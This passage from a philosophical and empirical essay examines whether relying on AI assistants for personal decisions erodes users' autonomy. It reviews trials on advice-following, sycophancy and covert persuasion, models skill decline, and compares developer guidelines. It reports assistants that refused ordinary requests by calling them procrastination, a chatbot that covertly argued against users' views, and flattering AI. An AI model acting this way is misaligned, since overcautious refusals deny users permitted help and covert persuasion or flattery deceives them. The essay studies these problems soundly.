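Potential disempowerment also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025. It became more common even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards personal topics doesn't fully explain the increase. The researchers could not tell whether the models had changed, the users had changed, or different users had started leaving ratings.

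### What single conversations leave out

The definition of situational disempowerment covers outcomes but not capacities, so someone could lose much of her ability to decide without being disempowered, as long as her beliefs stayed accurate and her actions fit her values. An excellent assistant might keep the woman in C in that condition for years. Competence theorists would say she had lost autonomy, but she would not count as disempowered under this definition.

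Sharma and colleagues partly close this gap by treating deskilling as disempowering when a person needs the lost skill to see her situation or to sense and act on her values. The ability to judge advice about one's own life seems to be such a skill. That makes C a hard case for their framework, because she has lost it but the outcomes remain good. Like the procedural theorists, they say that deference is not in itself disempowering, since adults sometimes choose to put themselves under someone's authority.

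The method is a more serious problem than the definition. The researchers analysed each conversation separately and could not follow a user from one to the next. On the scale for handing over actions, delegating significant but isolated decisions is moderate, and delegating many decisions across different areas of life is severe. If the woman asked about the job in March, her brother in June and her knee in September, each conversation would look moderate at most, although her conduct over the year would be severe.

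Readers of the transcripts also couldn't tell A from C, because a transcript would end at the same place whether the user thought about a recommendation for a week or acted on it within the hour. The low rates of severe cases are therefore not evidence that gradual loss is rare.

### How often people follow the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,302 people in the UK talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss either a problem with their health, career or relationships or, in a control group, their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. The figure was 77.7% when the model had personal details about them and 73.6% when it did not.

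People did not become noticeably more cautious as the stakes rose. The researchers had AI models grade how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each recommended action was, and more than 60% of people reported following even high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues think people may misjudge where AI is competent. People with serious problems may also have more reason to act. Following the advice was seldom a mistake, because it was mostly sound and a filter removed the 0.09% of messages that might have been harmful.

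The 75.6% is less striking because 59.5% of the control group also said they had followed advice, though they had only chatted about hobbies. Many of the answers evidently referred to minor suggestions. The answers are also self-reports, and a person who already planned to go to bed earlier could count as following advice to do so. Still, people more often reported following advice that had surprised them, which suggests that the model did more than repeat their plans.

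The woman in A also follows good advice. The trial did not test whether people could have explained the advice, found a fault in it or reached a decision without it, so it can't show how many of them were deferring.

Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and at the follow-up the two groups did not differ in well-being. Those who followed the advice reported larger gains in well-being than those who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to change something may both follow advice and feel better anyway.

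This only slightly weakens the defence that the woman has traded some competence for a better life, because she has taken advice for two years rather than once, and the benefit of a better job might take longer than three weeks to appear.

### Whether people respond to the reasons or the recommendation

Howell and the competence theorists would want to know why people follow the advice. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested this with everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one, you have agreed to sell an old laptop to your uncle for $200 and then discover you could get $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in the UK gave an answer, read an AI's recommendation to take the selfish option, and answered again. Some recommendations came with good reasons, others with only a restatement of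 the problem, and others with absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and feel unappreciated if sold too cheaply.

The experiment found no evidence that adding good reasons made a recommendation more persuasive. A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option, while absurd reasons backfired, moving them about 7 points towards the generous one. The researchers had not predicted the backfire, so it needs to be replicated.

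*Justification optional*, an experiment with 1,269 people, found that participants accepted moral advice no more readily when it came with reasons, whether they thought the adviser was a chatbot or a human.

Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it seems good enough. If so, there may be fewer people like the woman in A than people's own descriptions suggest. But the reason for taking an extra $100 is obvious, so a bare recommendation might prompt people to think of it, and stating it would then add nothing. Stated reasons could matter more in a decision like the woman's, where she might not think of everything a move would mean for her mother.

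The response to absurd reasons shows that people were checking the advice to some extent. However, rejecting a claim about sentient laptops takes little judgement, and the woman in C could do it easily. She struggles with recommendations that sound sensible but leave out something important, and the experiment did not include any of these.

An earlier experiment in the series is more worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on AI selectively. Participants first used an AI that gave either good advice or inappropriate, rambling advice, and then read its recommendation on a new dilemma. They rated the bad adviser much less trustworthy, but its recommendation influenced them just as much as the good adviser's. Under Lange's policy, users should hold back when a system has shown recurring errors, but these participants did not, even though they noticed the errors and said they trusted the system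 less.

### Weeks of advice and the preference for AI

People's choice of adviser can change over several weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week trial that recruited 1,400 American adults. Participants had 12 conversations with an AI that either supported their views, stayed neutral or challenged them, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where support could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

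People who used the flattering AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than among people who used the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 points compared with 5.70), though they spent just as much time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles of AI without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

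A flattering AI poses a different threat from the woman's assistant, because it confirms what people already think more than it replaces their judgement. Even so, the trial measured some things close to deliberation. The flattering AI did not reduce people's intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong, and it made them no more certain of their views than the neutral one did. This is mildly reassuring, though people can misjudge their own humility.

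In another, more worrying experiment by the same team, people who had one conversation with a flattering AI felt more strongly that they had discussed their problem enough than people who had used a neutral one. Someone who feels this way may never hear the challenges that Westlund expects an autonomous person to answer.

A preference for AI can also grow in people who did not want to use it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whichever they had originally wanted. In a 28-day study of 981 people run with OpenAI, daily conversations shifted preferences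 away from humans and towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal.

These studies are about emotional support, so they are only indirect evidence about decisions. But they suggest how the woman could have moved from asking an AI about notice periods to asking it about her brother without deciding to. The shift might still be reasonable, because people who expected little from an AI may have learned that it was better than they thought. Colburn would not count that as adaptation.

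*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that how competent and useful people thought an AI was, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly through repeated use. In the study, 992 people discussed relationship topics, such as repairing a strained relationship, with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version could draw on their earlier conversations, another had a profile based on a survey, and a third had no information about them. Personalisation had less effect on people's views of the AI, though it did affect how they sought advice and what they disclosed. It might matter more over longer periods, since five days of conversation gives an AI little to draw on, while the woman's assistant had two years of her confidences.

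### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Oshana's account raised the worry that a company could change its assistant's advice without telling anyone. The longest of these trials tested something similar. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

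Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. A company that covertly included its political views in everyday answers would apparently change opinion little in two months.

That is good news about one kind of covert influence, but it does not carry over easily to personal advice. The chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, and it was arguing against views that people already held. The woman asks directly for a verdict, often before she has formed a view. If her assistant began to favour a particular clinic, it could do so in the answer she requested. Her situation therefore partly resembles both conditions in the trial, because the recommendation is open but the motive behind it is hidden.

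### What young adults say about their own dependence

Milton and colleagues surveyed young adults, who described dependence on chatbots as combining constant use, a wish for efficiency, and delegation. They connected it with abilities that felt weaker, lost confidence, and a sense of inadequacy. The 74 who felt dependent used chatbots more often than the other 216, and their use had grown more over time. Most of them did not use chatbots to manage their feelings.

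They also agreed more strongly than the others that they used chatbots to improve their abilities, which seems to conflict with the feeling that their abilities were wasting away. Both could be true, since a student might learn to write better essays with a chatbot but find it harder to start one without it. Some may also have counted better work as better ability.

Self-reports are most useful for finding people like the woman in B, who sees her habit clearly and dislikes it. They are much less useful for C, because someone who can no longer judge advice may not notice any change. She could easily be among the 216 respondents who did not call themselves dependent.

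### The missing test of unaided deliberation

Together, these researchers measured whether people say they follow AI advice, how much it sways their opinions, whom they would rather ask, and how satisfied they are. None of them tested how well people deliberate about their own lives without AI after months of relying on it. Ibrahim and colleagues say it is an open question whether the effects they measured would grow or level off over months or years.

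The closest thing to such a test came at the end of the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants had to give unusual uses for a household object, with help from an AI that made some impossible suggestions. They believed that part of their bonus depended on giving plausible uses. The task tests whether people catch bad suggestions, which the woman cannot do in C. But participants still had the AI's help, and they did not need to consult their values to judge uses for a household object.

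These studies asked about personal decisions, but they did not take the AI away, as the experiments on fractions, programming and colonoscopy did. We therefore don't know how many adults, if any, have become worse at running their own lives by consulting an assistant. People follow its advice at a high rate, but this doesn't help to settle the question, because the woman follows most of the advice in both A and C.

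## Where the threshold lies and what would have to be measured

Even if a trial showed that adults who take their personal decisions to an AI assistant get worse at making them, we wouldn't know how far the woman's ability could decline before she lost her autonomy, because philosophers disagree about where the threshold lies. Each proposed threshold has a counterexample, and most would require a test that nobody has yet built.

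### Five candidate thresholds

On Christman's procedural account, the woman crosses the threshold when she would reject her habit on reflection. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that this threshold misses, called preference inversion, in which a person prefers to go on delegating, can no longer do the task unaided to a set standard, and discounts or denies the loss. She would not reject her habit, but only because she doesn't see what she has lost. Margondai and colleagues distinguish her from someone who delegates sensibly and either keeps the ability or knows what she has given up. If the woman in C admits that she has become bad at deciding, her preference is not inverted. Christman could reply that a person in denial isn't reflecting adequately, but then he would have to test what she has lost as well as record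 what she approves of.

Competence theorists could set the threshold at the point where the woman in C can no longer judge whether advice serves her values. So could Stoljar and Knutzen, who require a grasp of reasons. She is past that point by definition, but so are many people who seem to run their lives well. A retired bus driver wants his savings to last and to leave something to his daughters. He has never been able to tell a good investment plan from a poor one, so he follows his accountant, who has served his family honestly for thirty years. He keeps his autonomy partly because he has good grounds for this trust. In *Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy*, Bracker and van Woudenberg (2026) count trusting others with good reason as one feature of thinking for oneself. In their comparison of two people who use the writing tool Grammarly, a nine-year-old has minimal autonomy, while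 a professional editor's remains high. The threshold therefore cannot be an amount of use, because the effect of use depends on what the user can already do.

The threshold could instead be the point at which she could not manage without the assistant. Oshana's relational account gives the best reason for this, because the company would then have great power over her. But someone could fail this test and still deliberate. A blind tenant whose assistant reads out her post and describes the flats she might rent would be in difficulty within days of losing it, yet she weighs the flats herself. The test can also be too easy to pass. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants for two weeks for about half of 625 regular ChatGPT users. Some of those who lost access asked friends, relatives or colleagues instead.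 If the woman got through a month by asking her sister what to do, she would have managed without deliberating at all.

A competence theorist might instead say that a person has lost an ability only when she could not recover it in reasonable time. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn much faster than they first learned, but point out that they may have to decide before they have relearned. If the surgeon needs an answer on Friday and the woman needs two months of practice, her capacity to relearn doesn't help her decide about her knee. She could also keep that capacity for forty years and never use it.

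The last candidate threshold is that the loss reaches the decisions that shape her life. This fits Oshana's concern with control over a life as a whole, and *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, which gives special protection to the capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime. The counterexample is a man who chose his own wife and career but asks an assistant what to eat, what to wear, how to answer each message and when to go to bed. None of the answers shapes his life, but together they cover most of his day. The boundary is also vague. One person surveyed by Milton and colleagues knew someone who had asked a chatbot for a daily routine for their children, including bedtimes, and it is hard to say whether that counts as a decision that shapes a life.

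The most defensible threshold combines judgement with scope, so that the woman has lost a serious amount of autonomy if, for most of the decisions that shape her life, she can neither judge the advice nor give good grounds for trusting its source. The bus driver and the blind tenant fall below this threshold. So does the man who asks about his meals, which may mean the threshold is too lenient. A person can also lose autonomy by having a habit of reliance that she rejects on reflection, and this is the loss that affects the woman in B. Whether a person could manage alone shows how exposed she is, and how soon she could recover shows how long the loss would last.

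### Why basic autonomy needs so little

"Serious" here refers to the wide range between basic and ideal autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why the threshold for basic autonomy must be low. People with basic autonomy are responsible for their actions, have equal political standing and are protected from paternalism, while people who lack it, such as young children, are treated as needing care and supervision. If the threshold excluded most adults, it would put them under supervision too.

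Doctors already use a low threshold of this kind. *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents* describes the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool, which clinicians use to check whether a patient can make a particular medical decision. In a study of patients aged 6 to 18, children older than about 11 were generally competent to decide whether to take part in research. The woman in C would surely pass too, but passing would not show how two years of reliance had affected her judgement, because she could lose a great deal of it and still do as well as a twelve-year-old.

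A threshold for ideal autonomy has the opposite problem, because nearly everyone would fail it with or without an AI assistant. It therefore could not show which people assistants had harmed.

### A toy model of decline

A simple model shows how much depends on where the threshold lies. Its numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates.

Let C be a user's competence at making personal decisions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let p be the share of those decisions that she deliberates herself. Each week, practice raises C by g·p·(1 − C), so she gains less as she approaches the maximum. Disuse lowers it by d·(1 − p)·C, so she loses more when she has more to lose. Competence stops changing when the gain equals the loss:

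gp(1 − C) = d(1 − p)C

Solving for C gives the steady state:

C = gp / (gp + d(1 − p))

If g = 0.10 and d = 0.02, a user who deliberates about half of her decisions settles at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.01), or 0.83. If she deliberates about one in ten, she settles at 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.018), or 0.36. For her to stay at or above a threshold T in the long run, p, the share of decisions she deliberates about, must be at least dT / (g(1 − T) + dT). For a threshold of 0.5, that is 0.02 / 0.12, or one sixth.

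The gap between her competence and its steady state shrinks each week by the fraction gp + d(1 − p), which is 2.8% when p = 0.1. If she starts at 0.9, she falls below 0.5 after about 47 weeks. The table shows when she would cross other thresholds, with the same habit, if her skills faded at other rates.

| Weekly decay, d | Steady state | Crosses 0.7 | Crosses 0.5 | Crosses 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
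| 0.01 | 0.53 | after 40 weeks | never | never |
| 0.02 | 0.36 | after 16 weeks | after 47 weeks | never |
| 0.04 | 0.22 | after 7 weeks | after 19 weeks | after 45 weeks |

She would keep basic autonomy permanently in every row if it required only 0.2, but nobody who handed over any decisions could sustain ideal autonomy if it required 1.

Nobody has measured d for personal decisions, and estimates for other skills vary widely. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, fitted a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week to the Polish colonoscopy results, which happens to match the value used here, but they had to assume that forgetting caused the whole fall. For airline pilots they obtained 0.002 a month, about forty times slower. With the pilots' rate and p = 0.1, the user in the model would settle at 0.96, above her starting point.

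Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to a review of 53 studies of disused skills and found a half-life of about 48 days for cognitive skills. The curve levels off, so 48 days is the time it takes to lose half of what a person will eventually lose, which may be much less than half of the skill. If she instead lost half of her competence every 48 days, d would be about 0.10 and she would settle near 0.1.

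The model also assumes that she learns nothing from the decisions she hands over. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) assumes, more plausibly, that people learn a little from assisted work. If she learned a tenth as much from reading a recommendation as from deliberating, her steady state at p = 0.1 would rise from 0.36 to 0.51, and she would never fall below 0.5. Someone who reads the reasons, as the woman in A does, might learn that much.

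### When reliance feeds on itself

The most questionable assumption is that p stays fixed. The woman began by asking for facts and ended by asking for verdicts, so her p fell over time. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) get the same steady state as the toy model when the delegated share is constant. When they let people delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them, they get two stable outcomes, high skill with no delegation and low skill with complete delegation. Small differences in initial skill or reliance can decide which outcome a person reaches, and a more capable AI widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill.

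Krakauer's model uses the same competence equation as the toy model, except that the tool's transparency can lower maximum competence. It also makes reliance grow as competence falls. At one moderate level of access to the tool, competence settles at either 0.99 or 0.19, with a tipping point at 0.67. To recover from the lower state, a user has to cut her access well below the level it was at before her competence fell.

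In the toy model, the woman in C and the woman in D end up equally competent if they deliberate on the same share of their decisions. In Krakauer's model, the woman in D ends up far worse off. An untrained user collapses into dependence once access passes about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained user does so only past about 0.87.

If real people behave like this, their decline has a tipping point, and a study could locate it. That would not make it the threshold of autonomy. A user at 0.6 who is about to decline sharply may still judge advice well today, and a user who has settled at 0.4 may be in no danger of declining further. The tipping point shows when a warning is urgent, but there is little evidence so far that such a point exists. Park and colleagues, whose model predicts a similar collapse, acknowledge that current data support their decay rates but not the threshold for collapse.

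### What each account needs measured

The toy model treats competence as one number, but the philosophical accounts call for quite different measurements.

| Account | What researchers would measure | What would show a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Whether she wants her wish to ask the assistant to move her | She disowns the wish and keeps asking |
| Christman | How she feels about the habit once she knows how it arose, and whether she can reflect adequately | She feels deeply alienated from it, or can't reflect well enough to tell |
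| Meyers | Her skills in finding out what she wants, imagining options, reasoning and carrying out decisions, without the assistant | The skills have declined |
| Berofsky | How accurately she sees her situation | She misjudges it more than before |
| Stoljar, Knutzen | Whether she recognises and weighs good reasons, including ones the advice omits | She can't tell what should count |
| Benson | Whether she regards herself as competent to answer for her choices | She thinks others should ask the assistant instead |
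| Westlund | How she responds when a friend challenges a choice | She ignores the challenge or forwards it to the assistant |
| Oshana | Who can change, price or withdraw the assistant, and what alternatives she has | Others control too much of what she depends on |

Most of the evidence Oshana's account requires would come from contracts and markets, and none of it would require testing the woman's reasoning. Berofsky's row does not specify whether the assistant should be on during the test. Since philosophers disagree about whether the assistant's contribution counts as the woman's own, a careful study would test her with it on and with it off, and report both results.

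### How well existing scales fit

The obvious candidate for a ready-made test is the Adult Decision-Making Competence scale. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, list its six tasks:

- resisting the way a question is framed;
- recognising social norms;
- being neither too confident nor too unsure of one's answers;
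- applying decision rules;
- judging risks consistently;
- ignoring costs that one can no longer recover.

Researchers score the answers by how consistent they are with one another or how well they match an outside standard. In one framing item from *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults*, people rate ground beef described by how lean it is, and elsewhere rate the same ground beef described by how fatty it is. Someone who resists framing gives both descriptions the same rating.

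Scores on the scale are somewhat related to what happens to people in ordinary life. Parker and colleagues gave the scale to 360 people in Pittsburgh and asked which of 41 bad outcomes they had experienced, from bankruptcy to sunburn blisters. The lower-scoring half reported 32% of the outcomes that could have happened to them, and the higher-scoring half 25%. But low scorers were often poor as well, and the relationship weakened considerably once the researchers adjusted for age and socio-economic status.

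The list of outcomes includes divorce, which Parker and colleagues concede may be the best way out of a bad marriage. The list therefore cannot show whether someone who left his wife on an assistant's advice decided well. In *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making*, Geisler and Allwood (2015) found no significant link between avoiding the listed outcomes and life satisfaction among 175 Swedes, though those who avoided more of them reported fewer daily hassles. Geisler and Allwood recommend judging decisions by several criteria and use life satisfaction because it reflects people's own goals.

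The confidence task comes closest to measuring what the woman in C has lost, because it tests whether people know when they are likely to be wrong. The other tasks fit less well, since she could rate the beef consistently and ignore sunk costs but still be unable to see that a recommendation had left out her mother. None of the tasks involves judging advice or answering questions about one's own life.

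*Decision-making ability, psychopathology, and brain connectivity* proposes a broader measure, "decision acuity", which combines performance on several tasks. Among adolescents and young adults it rose with age and was reasonably stable over time, so a large fall on repeated testing would probably be real. The age range also suits D. But the measure mainly reflects how steadily people pursue rewards in the tasks, whereas the woman's difficulty is knowing what she should pursue.

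Asking people how autonomous they feel is no substitute for measuring their ability to deliberate. Zhao and colleagues banned one group from using AI. Two weeks after the ban ended, that group reported feeling more autonomous and more competent than the comparison group, though the difference had not been significant when the ban ended. They may have recovered some ability, or they may have been pleased with themselves for going without AI. Bracker and van Woudenberg describe the reverse error, "autonomy self-deception", in which people become dependent but still believe they are competent.

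### A study that would tell more

The most informative study would combine random assignment, a long period of use, unassisted tests and a period of recovery. Researchers could recruit 1,000 adults who already ask AI about personal decisions and give each of them one of three versions of an assistant for a year:

- one that recommends a course of action whenever they ask;
- one that makes them wait a day for a recommendation;
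- one that supplies facts and arguments but never a recommendation.

Everyone could keep using AI for work, and the restrictions would exempt urgent medical questions. This is more practical than a ban. Zhao and colleagues paid people $40 a week to give up AI, which would come to $2,080 per person over a year. Even in their short study, 20% of participants dropped out before the final survey, with more leaving the comparison group than the abstaining group. Of the abstainers who finished, only 81% had fully complied.

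The idea for the day's wait comes from *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles that randomly varied the cost of AI help. People asked for more help when it cost less. A delay should likewise lead people to ask for verdicts less often, without forbidding them to ask.

The researchers would test everyone without AI at the start and every three months. In one test, each participant would read recommendations written for someone in her position. Half would be sound, and half would read just as smoothly but omit something she had said she cared about. She would be scored on how well she told them apart, which is the ability missing in C. In another test, she would spend forty minutes writing about a real decision she faced. Judges who didn't know her group would rate whether she had considered real alternatives and connected them with her own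 values, whatever she decided. Her values might change during the year, so the researchers would need to ask about them again at each round of testing.

Researchers could help separate lost ability from lower effort by paying for good answers on some tests but not others, and by letting people skip questions as Liu and colleagues did.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, a protocol for studies of fact-checking, separates the later effect of past AI use from the immediate drop in performance when the tool is taken away. Suppose participants catch 80% of flawed recommendations with an assistant and 60% without it. The gap measures how much the assistant helps now, not whether their ability has declined, because they might have caught 60% before they ever used one. Comparing the 60% with their unaided scores from the start of the year would show any decline, provided the two tests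 were equally difficult and some participants took one version first while the rest took the other.

Every unassisted test is also practice, so frequent testing could protect the ability it is meant to measure. To check for this, a randomly chosen quarter of the participants could take only the first and last tests. Margondai and colleagues predict that ability holds up for a while and then drops sharply, at a different point for each person. If so, a group's average could decline smoothly even though every member's ability had dropped suddenly. Detecting the individual drops would still require many tests per person, perhaps monthly ones in a separate group.

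At each test, the researchers would ask participants whether they endorsed their habit, then show them their scores and a record of their requests and ask again. A person who guessed that her score had held steady when it had fallen would be denying the loss, as preference inversion requires. Someone who saw that her score had fallen and still endorsed the habit would be better evidence for the procedural view.

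For the last three months, half of the people who had received recommendations on request would get none, and the other half would get them after a day's wait. Tests after one week, one month and three months would show how quickly ability returned. A rebound within days would suggest people had stopped trying, while a slower one would suggest they were relearning. The toy model implies people moved to the delayed version should approach the level of those who had used it all year. If Krakauer is right, some would stay well below that level, because the same access can sustain either high or low competence. Asking people about the habit again after their ability had returned would show whether their approval of it had depended on the loss.

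Researchers would still learn little about D from such a study, because nobody could ethically assign fifteen-year-olds to grow up without making hard decisions. Researchers could randomly give some teenagers an assistant that asked for their view first, and follow them for several years, but this would measure the benefit of that design, not the full harm of never learning to deliberate.

### What data can and cannot settle

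Suppose that after a year the people who got recommendations on request catch 55% of the flawed ones, down from 70%, while the group without recommendations stays at 70%. Suppose also that 80% of the first group see their results and want to carry on. People who accept all these figures could still judge the case differently. Meyers could say that the first group had lost some autonomy. Christman could say that most of its members had not, provided they could still reflect adequately. Someone who counts the assistant as part of the user's mind would want to see the scores with it switched on.

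The study would measure whether ability falls, how fast, whether it returns, and whether people endorse the habit when they know its effects. It could not show which ability self-government requires or how much of it is enough. Before they start, the researchers must choose the smallest decline worth detecting, and that choice already involves a judgement about what matters.

Data could still make the philosophical dispute more or less pressing. If adults' scores didn't fall after several years of heavy AI use, C would have few real examples. If most people withdrew their approval once they regained the ability to deliberate, procedural and competence theorists would have much less to disagree about, because the approval would have depended on the damage.

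How much ability is enough also depends on what follows from having too little. The threshold must be very low if falling below it means that others may overrule the woman's decision about her knee, and a fall from 70% to 55% leaves her far above it. But that fall is more than enough to require a company to tell its customers what heavy use does to them.

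## Whether and how an assistant should resist a user's reliance

Even if a long trial showed that the woman in C had become much worse at judging advice, it would not follow that her assistant should start answering her questions with questions. Her sister might notice the same decline and still be right to share her own opinion about the knee. Anyone who wants the assistant to resist her reliance has to explain why the assistant, or the company behind it, owes her more than a good answer.

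### Where a duty could come from

One possible reason for an assistant to resist a user's reliance is that its answers contribute to her losing the ability to deliberate. A single answer takes away only one chance to practise, which is too little to matter, so a friend who occasionally advised her would have nothing to justify. But a company decides how its model will answer such requests in general. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says in discussing risky requests that the model's replies are more like policies than individual choices because so many people send it similar messages. A policy of giving a verdict whenever someone asks could therefore cause a loss that no single verdict causes.

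But contributing to a loss is not always wrong. A restaurant contributes when its regulars forget how to cook, but it has no duty to give them recipes. Contribution alone supports only modest duties, such as telling users what the company knows about the effects of heavy use.

The developer's profit from reliance adds less to the case for resisting it than one might expect. Dentists profit from bad teeth, and they owe their patients honesty and shouldn't encourage them to eat sweets. Similarly, a company that profits from reliance has a stronger duty not to promote it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a March 2026 update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in replies, such as "You'll never believe…". A reply that ends like this invites another message whether or not the user needs one. More messages don't always bring more profit, because a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the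 company more the more she asks. The company mainly needs her not to cancel, and she is unlikely to do so if she can't make a decision without the assistant.

The best reason for an assistant to resist a user's reliance is that she would want it to, because this appeals to her own judgement. In B, she has resolved to stop asking, so an assistant that helped her stop would be serving her. In A, this gives the assistant no reason to resist. It is hard to apply in C, because she approves of her habit now but might object to it if she still had the abilities she had two years ago.

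### Paternalism, ignorance and cost

Withholding an answer from the woman to protect her judgement is paternalistic, even if the assistant does it kindly. Christman would call this disrespectful even if her autonomy had declined somewhat, and Khader's argument suggests that people with no other adviser would suffer most. The charge of paternalism is much weaker against a reply that gives her the answer and adds something she can ignore. Whether a response is paternalistic therefore depends largely on whether she can still get the answer, and how easily.

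The assistant also knows little about her life. It often can't tell A from C, because she may have thought about the job for a week before typing her question. Askell and colleagues say Claude should be cautious about acting on its own judgement because it often lacks context, can't always check what people tell it, and may be unable to take time to reflect or consult a colleague. They are discussing an assistant that discovers a fraud, but the same limits apply to one that suspects its user of relying on it too much.

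*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects public reports of assistants that overstepped in this way. One user asked for another image prompt and said it was a final attempt. The assistant listed the images the user had already tried that day, called the requests procrastination and refused to help. Another assistant brought up a user's earlier remark about sleeping badly when it refused an unrelated technical request. These reports show how a guess about someone's habits can lead an assistant to refuse a request. Because Yang selected them, they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

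Resistance also burdens some people far more than others. A man recovering from a stroke may be able to read for only ten minutes at a time. If his assistant spends five of them asking what he thinks, he has five left for the decision. A blind user may have to listen to every extra sentence. Someone with severe attention problems may use an assistant because he gets stuck listing his options and leaves the gas bill unpaid. Some of these people would not regain the ability with practice, so resistance would burden them without preserving anything.

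A company could make exceptions for people who disclose a disability, but those people would then have to describe their medical history to get an ordinary answer. It would be better to let anyone switch the resistance off without giving a reason.

### What developers tell their models

Askell and colleagues ask Claude not to encourage reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They accept reliance the person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. They treat the case differently if the person has said she wants to improve her abilities.

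OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is the corresponding document for the models behind ChatGPT. To avoid being paternalistic, the October 2025 version lets users override as many of its instructions as possible. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025 and revised the document again in August 2026.

These documents use several ideas of autonomy, and they don't all give the same result in C.

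| Wording | Account it fits best | Result in C |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable reliance is what a person "would endorse on reflection" (Askell and colleagues) | Procedural, closest to Christman's | Acceptable, unless she can no longer reflect adequately |
| Claude should foster "independent thinking over reliance" (Askell and colleagues) | Competence | A loss, even if she approves |
| Trust in AI should respond to whether the AI is reliable (Askell and colleagues) | Substantive, in the version that requires a grasp of reasons | Acceptable only if she has good grounds for trusting the source |
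| The assistant should "maximize users' autonomy" and their ability to customise it (OpenAI) | A thin procedural view, without the reflection | Acceptable |
| The assistant should avoid contributing to isolation or emotional reliance (OpenAI) | Relational, in the causal version | Acceptable, unless the assistant is replacing other people |

Askell and colleagues leave Claude to weigh these considerations in each case. They also compare healthy dependence on AI to relying on a good doctor or an encyclopedia whose claims one can't easily check. This sensibly allows for someone like the retired bus driver, who can't judge his accountant's plans but has good reason to trust him. But the model must then tell well-founded trust from mere habit, which may not be possible from a single conversation.

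OpenAI's general wording is simpler and demands less. In a post about the Model Spec, OpenAI says it wants models to follow applicable instructions even when some people might disagree with the result, because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Autonomy in this sense is mostly the power to get the tool to do what one asks, which is a weaker standard than even Frankfurt's. The woman in B would get her answer every time, even though she wishes she would stop asking.

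The wording on emotional reliance is stricter. It comes from a section called "Respect real-world ties", which OpenAI does not let users override. Its examples cover emotional closeness, relationship advice and loneliness, so it is relevant to the woman's quarrel with her brother but hardly to her knee. The section is meant to keep people connected to the wider world, but she could have plenty of friends and still be unable to judge advice.

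A commentary in Lawfare criticises Anthropic for treating the autonomous rational agent as the basic unit of moral concern. This is a fair description of what Askell and colleagues write about a user's right to make her own decisions. It fits their passages on dependence less well, since they also worry that one model talking to so many people could make their views more alike. Oshana would object instead that these passages address how Claude treats its users rather than what limits Anthropic's power to change Claude.

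### Responses, from least to most interfering

An assistant has many options between answering immediately and refusing. The table ranks seven of them by how much they interfere with the woman's request.

| Response | What she gives up | Who would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the reasons behind the advice | A little reading time | Every account |
| Asking for her view first | A moment, if she can skip the question | Meyers and Westlund; procedural theorists if she can switch it off |
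| Offering hints before the answer | The answer, until she asks again | Meyers, especially in D; procedural theorists if she wants to learn |
| Pointing out a pattern of reliance | Some privacy and perhaps some confidence | Christman, because it shows her how the habit arose; Benson if it doesn't demean her |
| Holding her to limits she has set | Whatever she chose to give up | Every account, if she can lift the limits |
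| Delaying the answer without her agreement | Time | Possibly Meyers and Ferdman; procedural theorists at most in B |
| Refusing | The answer | None of them clearly, for an adult |

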